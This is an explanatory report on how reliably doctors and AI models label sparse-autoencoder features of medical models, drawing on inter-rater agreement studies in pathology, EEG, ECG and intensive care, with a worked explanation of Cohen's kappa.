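# How reliable are domain experts at labeling what model features mean

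## What experts do when they label a feature, and how agreement is measured

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Researchers can record a model's internal activity as long lists of numbers that change with every input, but they can't read the model's concepts directly from those numbers. A common approach is to split the activity into features, which are directions or units that are active on some inputs and inactive on most others. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as a bridge or a collapsed lung. Because features come without names, a person or another AI model has to look at the inputs on which a feature is active and write a label, a short description of what the feature responds to.

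Almost any careful reader can label features of everyday text. Features of models that analyze X-rays or intensive-care records are harder to label, because it takes medical training to see what a set of cases has in common, so researchers ask doctors to write or check the labels. Anyone who later uses the labels to audit the model depends on their being correct. This is hard to establish, because "expert-labeled" can refer to several different jobs, and studies often report how well the experts agreed with one another, which does not measure how well their labels fit the model.

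### From a chest X-ray to a label

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) broke the model's internal activity into features and labeled nearly all of them. One of those features serves as an example here. The model takes in a patient's X-ray, optionally with an earlier image and report, and splits this input into tokens, small pieces of image or text. By the middle layer of the model, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers.

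Reading those numbers one at a time does not work. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have units (researchers call this superposition), so a single number helps represent many unrelated things. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a review for a medical audience, explains that the information for a concept like "heart failure" is spread across many units.

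A sparse autoencoder undoes some of this mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activity while leaving the model itself alone. Write *x* for one token's list of numbers. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f*, with one entry per feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training finds the values of the *W* and *b* terms. In the simplest version, training minimizes

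$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt list. The right-hand term adds up the entries of *f*, which penalizes every active feature, so training pushes most entries to zero. Each active feature contributes a fixed direction (a column of *W<sub>d</sub>*), scaled by how active it is, and these contributions add up to approximately *x*. Bouzid and colleagues used a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest entries, on average 256 per token out of 16,384.

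Feature labels don't cover the part of a model's activity that the approximation leaves out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original.

This training doesn't give features medical labels, so feature 11,240 of MAIRA-2 was at first identified only by its number. To label it, Bouzid and colleagues collected 50 examples, half from the top tenth of the feature's activity and half on which it was inactive. They gave the text of these examples to GPT-4o, which wrote "Descriptions of findings related to chest tube placement or removal." In other studies, a doctor writes the label from similar material. Labelers usually see top-activating examples,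 the inputs on which the feature is most active, so they see little of what it does at lower levels of activity. Templeton and colleagues, for example, illustrated their features from the top 20.

Labelers also have to read the text around the highlighted word, because a model can store a medical concept at the position of a word like "and". *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) examined a model that assigns billing codes to clinical notes. An older explanation method had highlighted the word "and", seemingly by mistake, as the evidence for a code meaning postoperative wound infection. When the researchers passed the model's internal representation of that "and" through a sparse autoencoder, they found an active feature for failure of wound healing.

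### Four ways to ask an expert

The most open task is free naming, in which the expert looks at the examples and names the feature in their own words. This can reveal a concept nobody expected, which makes it valuable early in a project, but the answers are hard to score. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin" (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). One doctor might name it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". It isn't obvious that the doctors disagree. Both conditions usually result from the same coronary artery disease, a raised troponin level distinguishes them, and the two names might predict the feature's activity about equally well. Before anyone can count agreement, someone has to judge whether two names match.

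Giving the expert a fixed list removes this problem. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers (not doctors) to sort features of Google's Gemma-2-9b, each shown with its machine-written explanations, into five categories. An explanation could be good, miss a surface pattern such as a word fragment, or miss a shared topic or tone. The other two categories were for faults in the feature itself, which could lack a coherent pattern or split a concept arbitrarily with a neighboring feature. Agreement can then be measured by counting how often the researchers chose the same category.

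Experts who label features from a fixed list of concepts can only find what is on the list. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises this objection to Network Dissection, an early method that named units of image networks by matching them against a set of human-labeled concepts. The same limit applies to Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), who tied 69 of 2,048 features to gland patterns that pathologists had outlined on prostate tissue in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. The other 1,979 features have no name. Some may track nothing of interest, while others may track something real that wasn't on the list.

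Rating a label that a language model has written is quicker still. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians scored 30 labels, from a dictionary of 1,280 features, on a five-point scale, and the mean ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. Scores like these show that the clinicians found the labels plausible, but not whether different labels would have fitted better, because the clinicians saw no alternatives. It can also be unclear whether a rater is scoring how well the label fits the evidence or only whether it names a recognizable clinical pattern.

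A more explicit scale helps with that. Templeton and colleagues used one from 0, where the feature is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text that activates it. The rater was another AI model, Claude 3 Opus. The scale applies only to text that activates the feature, so a label could score 3 and still fit a lot of text that doesn't activate it.

In a prediction task, people's answers are checked against the model's recorded activity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes the design that brought this approach to image networks. People saw the images on which a unit was most and least active, then picked which of two new images also activated it strongly, so guessing would score 50%. Wu and colleagues asked a physician and a medical scientist trainee to find the odd one out among five words shown in context. Four of the words were among a feature's strongest activators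 and one was drawn at random, so guessing would score 20%.

The main advantage of such an answer is that it can be marked right or wrong without a second opinion. But a correct answer doesn't show that the expert could name the concept. Wu and colleagues note that some of their features were easy simply because the same word kept repeating. The score also depends heavily on the wrong options. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran a version without human raters in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. One AI model described CT and MRI features, and a separate run of the same model tried to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features in one image model and 70 of 100 in another. These were the 100 features in each model that had scored highest for monosemanticity (responding to one recognizable concept), and the four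 wrong descriptions were drawn at random from other features. Even a description as loose as "CT of the abdomen" would be easy to pick if the other four were about heads and knees.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item, whether or not the answer is right. A label's accuracy is how well it predicts when the feature is actually active in the model. Bouzid and colleagues measured accuracy by giving a language model each label and asking it to predict whether the feature would be active on each of up to 200 fresh examples. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) with recall (the share of real activations that the label caught). A perfect label scores 1, and they treat 0.5 as chance.

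The chest tube label scored 0.96. It was exceptional: only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) had labels above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. One of the failures, at 0.43, was "Enlargement of cardiac silhouette often with pulmonary vascular changes." Any radiologist would recognize that finding, and a panel that rated the phrase for plausibility would probably approve it. As a description of this feature it was no better than a guess. (Some of the blame may belong to the procedure. GPT-4o saw only text, so it could easily have mislabeled a feature that tracks something visible in the image.)

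Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what switches a feature on. To test how the feature affects the model's output, researchers switch it off (ablation) or turn it up. One MAIRA-2 feature's label, "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", scored 0.86. When Bouzid and colleagues turned that feature up, more than half of the reports changed in unrelated ways and almost none changed as expected.

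Experts can also agree on a label that is wrong. The clearest demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined single neurons of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For each neuron, two annotators looked at the ten sentences that activated it most and noted any pattern. Both annotators saw a pattern for 20 of the 25 neurons, neither saw one for 3, and they disagreed on the other 2.

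Neuron 221 in BERT, a typical case, showed different patterns on text from three different sources. Its top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, which suggested the label "song titles". Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date, and those from novels showed people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Across four such collections, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns. The sentences really did share the patterns that annotators found, so the annotators had not been careless. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so that the ten strongest sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. Both annotators still found a pattern 82% of the time when the directions were picked at random.

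Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce cleaner units than raw neurons, and to some extent they do, but their labels contain the same kind of error. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the existing label "third-person singular verbs". Text written to match that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a subtler case, a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score despite being too broad, so accuracy also depends on the data. In an informal check of some of their own features, the researchers found that about half had essentially perfect labels and the other half had labels that were too broad to varying degrees. Bouzid and colleagues saw the same tendency,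 with recall consistently higher than precision.

These cases are examples of bias, an error that raters share. Noise is variation between judgments of the same item. If ten doctors see only the Quora sentences and all write "song titles", their labels have no noise, but all ten are wrong. Agreement statistics measure noise but not bias, and adding raters averages out noise without reducing bias.

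Showing raters only top-activating examples is an obvious source of bias, because they all see the same narrow range of the feature's activity. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by drawing five examples from each quarter of the activity range. Their experts disagreed mostly because some accepted explanations more readily than others, which this report counts as noise. However, one expert read the machine-written explanations before the examples and later had to reverse three labels as a result. If all three experts had worked in that order, they might well have made the same mistakes, which would have raised agreement.

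Kim and colleagues give their experts' hand labels an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the five categories. This score measures agreement with one more expert, because the reference standard was one author's reading of the same evidence, made with help from an AI model. They say that this reading isn't independent ground truth.

### Kappa

Raw percentages of agreement flatter the raters, since two people who answer without looking will still match some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa. *Beyond kappa* sets out its two ingredients: the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>*, which is the share of items on which two raters match, and the expected agreement *p<sub>e</sub>*, which is the share on which they would match if each kept their own habits (say, answering "yes" 70% of the time) but the answers had nothing to do with each other. Then

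$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that chance would give, and negative for anything worse.

Related statistics cover other kinds of ratings and numbers of raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales. It counts a near miss as partial agreement, so a 4 against a 5 lowers the score less than a 1 against a 5. The analyst chooses the weights, and the choice affects the result. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. It measures how often a randomly chosen pair of ratings of the same item matches, and it estimates chance agreement from all the ratings pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for categories, ranks and numbers, even when some ratings are missing. Missing ratings are common. Of the 233 features that Kim and colleagues' experts finished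 labeling by hand, 200 had a label from only one expert.

Suppose two raters each judge whether 100 features are monosemantic. Each says yes to 90, and they agree on 88.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A: no | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The raters' 88% agreement is only 6 points higher than chance would produce. Two people who each said yes 90% of the time at random would both say yes to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the features and both say no to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa divides the raters' 6-point gain over chance by the largest possible gain, 18 points, which gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. For someone who wants to know which features to distrust, agreement on rejections matters much more than the overall 88%, and rater B rejected only four (40%) of the ten features that rater A rejected.

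If each rater had said yes to half of the features, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Two raters who each reject five features out of 100, with no overlap, agree on 90% but get a kappa of −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar scenarios, including one with a negative kappa. This gap between agreement and kappa arises whenever one answer dominates. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, that may happen because most items really are of one kind or because a rater leans toward one answer, and kappa can't distinguish these causes.

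This is a weakness of kappa. If most features are monosemantic and both experts correctly see that, their agreement comes from skill, but kappa still treats much of it as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports this criticism, and another that kappa's model of chance is unrealistic because it assumes raters always guess. Two experts who judge independently and are each right about 93% of features of either kind will agree on 87% of features, whether half or 95% of the set is monosemantic. Kappa, however, is 0.74 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

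The kappa of 0.33 in the worked example doesn't show that the raters were poor, because 100 features with so few rejections are weak evidence of whether the raters can tell the two kinds apart. Researchers can fix this by including more features of the rarer kind. If they can't, they can publish the full table of counts or, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* recommends, calculate agreement for each category separately.

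Many papers translate kappa into words instead. On the most popular scale, which the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, agreement is "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary. Joseph Fleiss later called everything below 0.40 "poor", so the agreement in the worked example is fair or poor depending on the scale. Neither scale adjusts for how lopsided the answers were or how many items the raters shared. Kim and colleagues report kappas from 0.48 to 0.66 for their experts and describe the agreement as moderate to substantial. Their counts imply that any two of the experts had finished labeling only 16 to 25 of the same features by hand. A kappa based on about 20 items has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 in either direction, so a value near the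 middle of their range is compatible with anything from "fair" to "almost perfect" agreement.

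## How often doctors disagree about the same slide, tracing or patient

Kim and colleagues' experts labeled too few of the same features to show how noisy expert labels are. Medicine has much larger studies, in which researchers gave many doctors the same slides, tracings or patient records and counted how often their answers matched. The doctors' task was similar to labeling features because they looked at complicated evidence and decided which category it belonged to. Their results give a baseline for how much an answer depends on which expert gives it and when.

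### Clear cases and borderline cases

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope, and other doctors usually treat their diagnosis as final. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists in eight US states to read breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 of 240 cases, one slide per case, and chose from 14 diagnostic terms, which the researchers grouped into four categories. The reference standard was the diagnosis three internationally recognized breast pathologists agreed on after discussion.

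The 6,900 readings matched the reference 75% of the time overall. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), only 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it), and 87% for benign tissue without atypia. Of the 27 pathologists who read one atypia slide, 13 diagnosed atypia, 9 diagnosed benign tissue without atypia, and 5 diagnosed DCIS.

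The three panel members also had trouble with atypia. Their own diagnoses before the discussions matched the panel's final diagnosis in 80% of atypia readings, compared with 97% for DCIS and for invasive cancer. Elmore and colleagues add that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' categories do. The 48% therefore measures how often participants agreed with the panel, which may not be how often they were right.

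The same group later gave 187 pathologists 48 skin biopsies each, again from a pool of 240 (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017, *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*). The biopsies ranged from ordinary moles to advanced melanomas. Between 36 and 39 pathologists read each one, so noise can be measured without a panel. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment they would lead to. Two pathologists reading the same slide chose the same class 55% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read their slides again without being told they had seen them before.

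| Class chosen at first reading | Another pathologist chose the same class | The same pathologist chose it again |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 71% | 77% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 45% | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 46% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 77% | 83% |
| All classes | 55% | 67% |

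Both studies deliberately included a larger share of difficult cases than a pathologist would normally see. In ordinary practice, about 83% of these skin biopsies are class I. After adjusting for that, Elmore and colleagues estimate that an expert panel would confirm 83% of all skin diagnoses, but only 26% of class II diagnoses. The adjustment raises the overall figure only because it gives easy slides more weight. Agreement on feature labels will likewise depend on which features are chosen.

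*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among more specialized readers. Eight international experts sorted 792 consecutive suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or something else. The overall kappa was 0.70, and all eight experts agreed on 54% of the lesions. For non-invasive melanoma, kappa was 0.43, and the experts were unanimous on only 10 of 73 cases. They were unanimous on 22% of invasive melanomas up to 1 mm thick and 81% of those over 4 mm.

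The rise from 0.42 to 0.70 is not evidence of progress, because the German study had more experienced readers and a more typical mix of cases. It also put all moles in one category, so nobody had to separate moderately abnormal moles from mildly abnormal ones. Its experts still had very different thresholds for diagnosing non-invasive melanoma, with individual rates ranging from 4.7% to 18.6% of lesions on the same slides.

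### Disagreeing with oneself

The right-hand column of the table is arguably more surprising. Pathologists put 644 slides in class II on first reading. When they read those slides again, they put 227 back in class II, 170 in class I, 182 in class III and 65 in the two invasive classes. Across all slides, the kappa between a pathologist's two readings was 0.57.

Pathologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of the same slide 45% of the time and with their own earlier reading 33% of the time. Much of the disagreement between two pathologists therefore comes from inconsistency in each one's own readings rather than from a lasting difference of opinion.

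Breast pathologists are no more consistent. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier result in which pathologists who reread their own cases after about six months repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. Self-agreement can be much higher on other material. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pooled 24 studies that compared readings of the same case on a screen and through a microscope, nearly always by the same pathologist. The two readings matched completely in 92% of cases, and in 98% if clinically unimportant differences are ignored. An easier mix of cases may explain most of the gap.

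This means feature labels from a single expert are noisy, even though a study with one labeler per feature will show no disagreements.

### When each expert's answers train a model

When doctors' answers become training data, their disagreements affect every later case as well as the original patient. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) asked 11 intensive-care consultants (senior specialists) at a Glasgow hospital to independently rate the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record held only six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen level in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.38.

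The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.26 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

The models also relied on different evidence. In consultant 4's model, the dose of noradrenaline mattered most for rating a patient as stable, while in consultant 2's it was the oxygen supplied. The models for consultants 2 and 8 reproduced their ratings relatively well, which suggests that both consultants were applying fairly consistent rules. But consultant 2 rated 10% of the Glasgow records E and 3% C (the middle category), while consultant 8 rated 2% E and 37% C. On the Bern records, consultant 2's model likewise predicted E more often than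 consultant 8's (11% against 1.5%), and the kappa between the two models was 0.27.

Some of the disagreement between models surely comes from the training rather than the consultants. Sixty examples are very few for a five-category model, and two models trained on the same consultant's ratings from different weeks might not have agreed well either. Sylolypavan and colleagues left measuring each consultant's consistency to later work, and suggest doing it by including repeated records. But the contrast between consultants 2 and 8 is hard to attribute to small samples alone, because it was already present in their ratings.

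A feature label can be used in a similar way to training data, though it isn't training data in this sense. If an auditor searches a model for every feature labeled "unstable patient", the results depend on one labeler's threshold for calling a patient unstable.

### Brain waves and heart tracings

Doctors' agreement on electrical recordings ranges from poor to nearly perfect, so comparing these cases can help show what agreement depends on. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records brain waves, and doctors use it to detect seizures that cause no visible convulsions. The Salzburg criteria are written rules for this diagnosis. In *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, two raters applied them to 469 recordings and reached a kappa of 0.55.

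The raters scored 107 recordings differently. In a third of these, they disagreed about the criteria for slow rhythmic activity, and in another 29% about whether a pattern was fluctuating. Typically, one rater saw fluctuating rhythmic waves where the other saw irregular slow ones. They disagreed despite having the same rules because applying words such as "rhythmic" and "fluctuating" requires judgment. Agreement may well be worse without shared rules. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study of EEG experts looking for periodic discharges in intensive-care recordings, where the average kappa was 0.38.

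EEG readers sometimes agree closely. In *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* (2026), two neurophysiologists classified 64 recordings, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.87 to 1.00, although the recordings came from only 16 patients.

Agreement on heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) is near the top of the range. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) had two cardiologists independently check 827 tracings for six abnormalities, to provide a reference standard for testing a model. Kappa was 0.96 for each of two kinds of bundle branch block (a delay in the electrical signal to one side of the heart), 0.90 for a fast heart rate, 0.84 for a slow one, 0.83 for atrial fibrillation and 0.74 for first-degree block (a delay in the signal between the upper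 and lower chambers).

The cardiologists agreed more closely than these kappas suggest, because each abnormality was present in only 13 to 36 of the 827 tracings, and each disagreement lowers kappa sharply when most tracings get the same answer. The kappas imply that the cardiologists disagreed on roughly 14 tracings for first-degree block and about 2 for left bundle branch block.

The cardiologists had a lot of help, though. They followed a published standard and chose from a preset list, and the software showed them automatic measurements of each tracing. Whether a heart is beating faster than 100 times a minute is barely a matter of opinion with the measurement on the screen. (A wrong measurement could also have led both cardiologists to the same wrong answer, which would have raised kappa.)

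### What predicts agreement

Doctors seem to agree much more when the label is sharply defined. *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers* reports on 405 breast tumors, each of which was read three times. The average kappa was 0.92 for the yes-or-no question of whether a tumor carried estrogen receptors, 0.73 for Ki67 (a marker of how many cells are dividing), and 0.58 for grade (an overall judgment of how abnormal the tissue looks).

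A sharp definition doesn't help with cases right at the cutoff. Most of the errors Ribeiro and colleagues' model made were on borderline measurements, such as a heart rate just under 100. Cardiology residents had the same difficulty. They made 11 errors on first-degree block in the test, and a reviewer attributed 8 of them to measurement.

The most consistent predictor of agreement in these studies is how far a case is from the boundary between categories. This explains the results for atypia, class II moles and thin melanomas. It may also apply in intensive care, where the consultants' models agreed somewhat more about patients who were about to die than about patients who were about to be discharged. Experts can partly tell when a case is near a boundary. In the breast study, confident readings matched the reference 79% of the time and unconfident ones 60%, so it is worth taking a few seconds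 to ask labelers how sure they are.

Training and practice help less than one might hope. Breast pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, and those who read fewer than five matched it 72% of the time. The gap was wider for thin invasive melanomas. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) reports that general pathologists missed the reference class for 66% of them, compared with 44% for pathologists with specialist training in skin. Specialists had little advantage on thicker melanomas, which are clearer cases, missing 26% compared with 29% for general pathologists.

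Part of that advantage may only be specialists agreeing with other specialists, since the three people who set the reference were experienced skin pathologists. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* notes that when a lesion could be either a melanoma or a mole, specialists lean toward melanoma and general pathologists toward a mole. It also describes a study in which pathologists reread old slides without knowing the diagnoses made 20 years earlier. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called abnormal moles. The tissue was the same, so the profession's shared threshold must have changed. Shared training reduces noise, but pathologists who have had it can still make the same mistakes.

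Melanoma specialists may have been no more consistent than other pathologists. In *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions*, 16 specialists used the same five-class scheme on 48 lesions and reached weighted kappas of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.42 for the 187 pathologists. But weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and applying the two most common sets of weights to the counts that Elmore and colleagues published for skin gives 0.61 and 0.73.

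Doctors also disagree more when they have more categories to choose from, partly for reasons unrelated to skill. The skin pathologists chose from 56 terms and used 10 different ones for the average slide. One slide got 18 terms from 36 pathologists. Many of these terms would lead to the same treatment, so sorting them into five classes removed a lot of disagreement that didn't matter, along with some that might have. Pathologists are also least consistent on the finer distinctions in prostate cancer. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, call the standard grading system subjective and highly variable between observers. When pathologists at two English hospitals reconsidered their reports after seeing an AI system's reading, they changed 21 of 386, and 19 of those changes were to the grade rather than to whether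 cancer was present.

### Are features harder or easier?

Doctors naming an unfamiliar feature have few of these advantages. They have no written definition to apply, because the task is to find one. If they can choose any name, the number of possible categories is unlimited, and their agreement will probably be closer to that on the slide with 18 diagnoses than to that on the heart tracings. Doctors who label features also don't get the practice that a pathologist gets from reading 20 cases a week, and they rarely find out whether a label was right.

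Doctors share a medical education, which helps them recognize what is in the examples, but it isn't always enough to make them agree, even about plain text. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study in which clinical annotators tried to identify pneumonia from chest X-ray reports. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.085.

Medical training is also less useful when a feature responds to something that isn't medical. MAIRA-2 has a feature for notifying someone by telephone, and image models may have features for blurring or for marks left by the equipment. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists made 146 paired readings of breast tissue with a new type of microscope. Their kappa was 0.94 for whether a tumor was present and 0.36 for whether the image contained artifacts. The low kappa partly reflects lopsided answers, since they still agreed about artifacts 84%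 of the time. But they were clearly much better at the task they had trained for.

Rare patterns cause a similar problem. *Interictal and seizure‐onset scalp electroencephalographic patterns in malformations of cortical development* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.98 for common isolated discharges in 34 EEG recordings and about zero for several patterns that the raters rarely saw. With so few observations, a score of zero may reflect the limits of the statistic more than disagreement among the raters. Many model features are also rare, so a study of feature labels that samples cases at random could have the same problem.

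Features should arguably still be easier to label. Labelers usually see top-activating examples, which are extreme cases by construction, and doctors tend to agree on those. Labelers also see 10 or 20 examples together rather than a single slide, so misreading one need not make the label wrong. If a feature's strongest examples are all thick melanomas, eight experts will probably give it similar names.

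I think this argument is right about some features, but the examples that activate a feature most strongly needn't be medically extreme. Suppose a model has a feature for atypia in breast tissue. Its strongest examples will be slides full of changes that some pathologists call benign and others call atypical or DCIS, so showing labelers 20 of them at once may give them 20 borderline cases to disagree about.

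The argument holds best for features whose strongest examples are far from any diagnostic boundary. Researchers could check this by having pathologists diagnose the examples one at a time before anyone names the feature.

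## Intensive-care doctors rating labels written by a machine

The clinicians who scored 30 feature labels for Yeo and colleagues rated them above 4 out of 5 on average, but agreed much less about which labels deserved the high scores. The published counts show how both can be true, and why the average is weak evidence that any particular label is right.

### What the doctors saw

Yeo and colleagues studied models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of a patient's intensive-care record. The record covers 135 variables, including blood pressure, lab results and drug doses. The autoencoder ties each feature to a few of these variables and up to four time windows within the stay, which gives the features more structure than usual. One feature is active when two markers of kidney function rise while urine output falls. Patients for whom it was active had about five times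 the odds of dying.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, named this feature "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria" (oliguria is low urine output). For each feature, the model received the three main variables, the odds ratio for death, how often the feature was active, and the raw measurements from up to 20 stays that ranked highest for it. It returned a name of two to six words and a short description.

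Each doctor then saw the label with nearly the same evidence: the three variables, the odds ratio and up to ten of the stays. All four doctors worked at tertiary hospitals (large referral centers) and had at least ten years of experience. Yeo and colleagues don't give the doctors' specialties, so some may not have been intensive-care doctors.

On the scale, 1 meant completely wrong, 2 partially related but misleading, 3 vaguely correct but imprecise, 4 mostly accurate with minor issues, and 5 accurate and clinically meaningful.

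### High scores, but for different labels

No doctor gave any label a 1. The other scores were as follows.

| | Gave a 2 | Gave a 3 | Gave a 4 | Gave a 5 | Mean | Share scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 4.17 | 77% |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 4.07 | 70% |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 4.20 | 77% |
| Rater 4 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 4.40 | 90% |

A doctor's mean depends only on that doctor's own scores. Shuffling each doctor's 30 scores at random among the labels would leave every number in the table unchanged but reduce agreement between the doctors to about zero.

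The doctors' scores agreed more than shuffled scores would, but not much more. Weighted kappa between pairs of doctors ranged from 0.11 to 0.47, using quadratic weights, which count a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap. With only 30 labels, the lowest value is indistinguishable from chance agreement. Two doctors' scores for the same label differed by 0.77 points on average. Based on the table, that difference would have been about 0.97 points if each doctor had given the same mix of scores but independently of the others.

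Yeo and colleagues also report that 16 of the 30 labels (53%) got a 4 or 5 from "all three raters". Four doctors took part, so the phrase may be left over from an earlier version of the study. Whether it means three raters or four makes little difference here. If the doctors had scored independently, 41% of labels would have got a 4 or 5 from all of the first three raters, and 37% from all four. The maximum possible was 70%, because rater 2 gave only 21 labels a 4 or 5. The reported 53% is roughly halfway between the level expected from independent scoring and the maximum, so the doctors did share some sense of which labels were good.

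The low scores matter more for finding bad labels. The doctors gave eight 2s, spread over six labels. Rater 1 gave five of them, and at least three of those five labels got a 3 or better from every other doctor. An auditor using only rater 1's scores would have rejected one label in six as misleading, compared with none using only rater 4's. With agreement this low, it would take several doctors to get a stable score for a single label.

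### What they disagreed about

Yeo and colleagues describe two common kinds of disagreement among the six labels. Some labels named a specific cause that the evidence couldn't establish, such as "Cardiogenic Shock". This label attributes shock, a failure of the circulation to supply the organs, to a failing heart, but infection or blood loss can also cause it, and the feature's variables did not distinguish among these causes. Other labels were for features associated with survival, whose example stays included both patients doing well and patients doing badly.

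Two doctors could give "Cardiogenic Shock" different scores without disagreeing about medicine. One might call the label mostly accurate because the feature clearly responds to shock, while the other might call it misleading because naming the heart is unjustified. The scale doesn't specify how much to lower the score of a label that is too specific, so better instructions could probably remove some of the noise. That would be worth doing, because someone who searched the model for features about heart failure would find this one and might conclude that the model distinguishes kinds of shock.

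Some labels for other features in the dictionary leave out evidence that doesn't fit. The three main variables of "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" are two measures of acidity in the blood and a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the insulin may only reflect which patients are diabetic. "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" depends partly on a marker of heart strain that nobody had measured in any of the stays shown. Both labels describe only the evidence a doctor would recognize, and it isn't obvious whether a rater should mark them down for omitting the rest.

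### Why a high average is weak evidence

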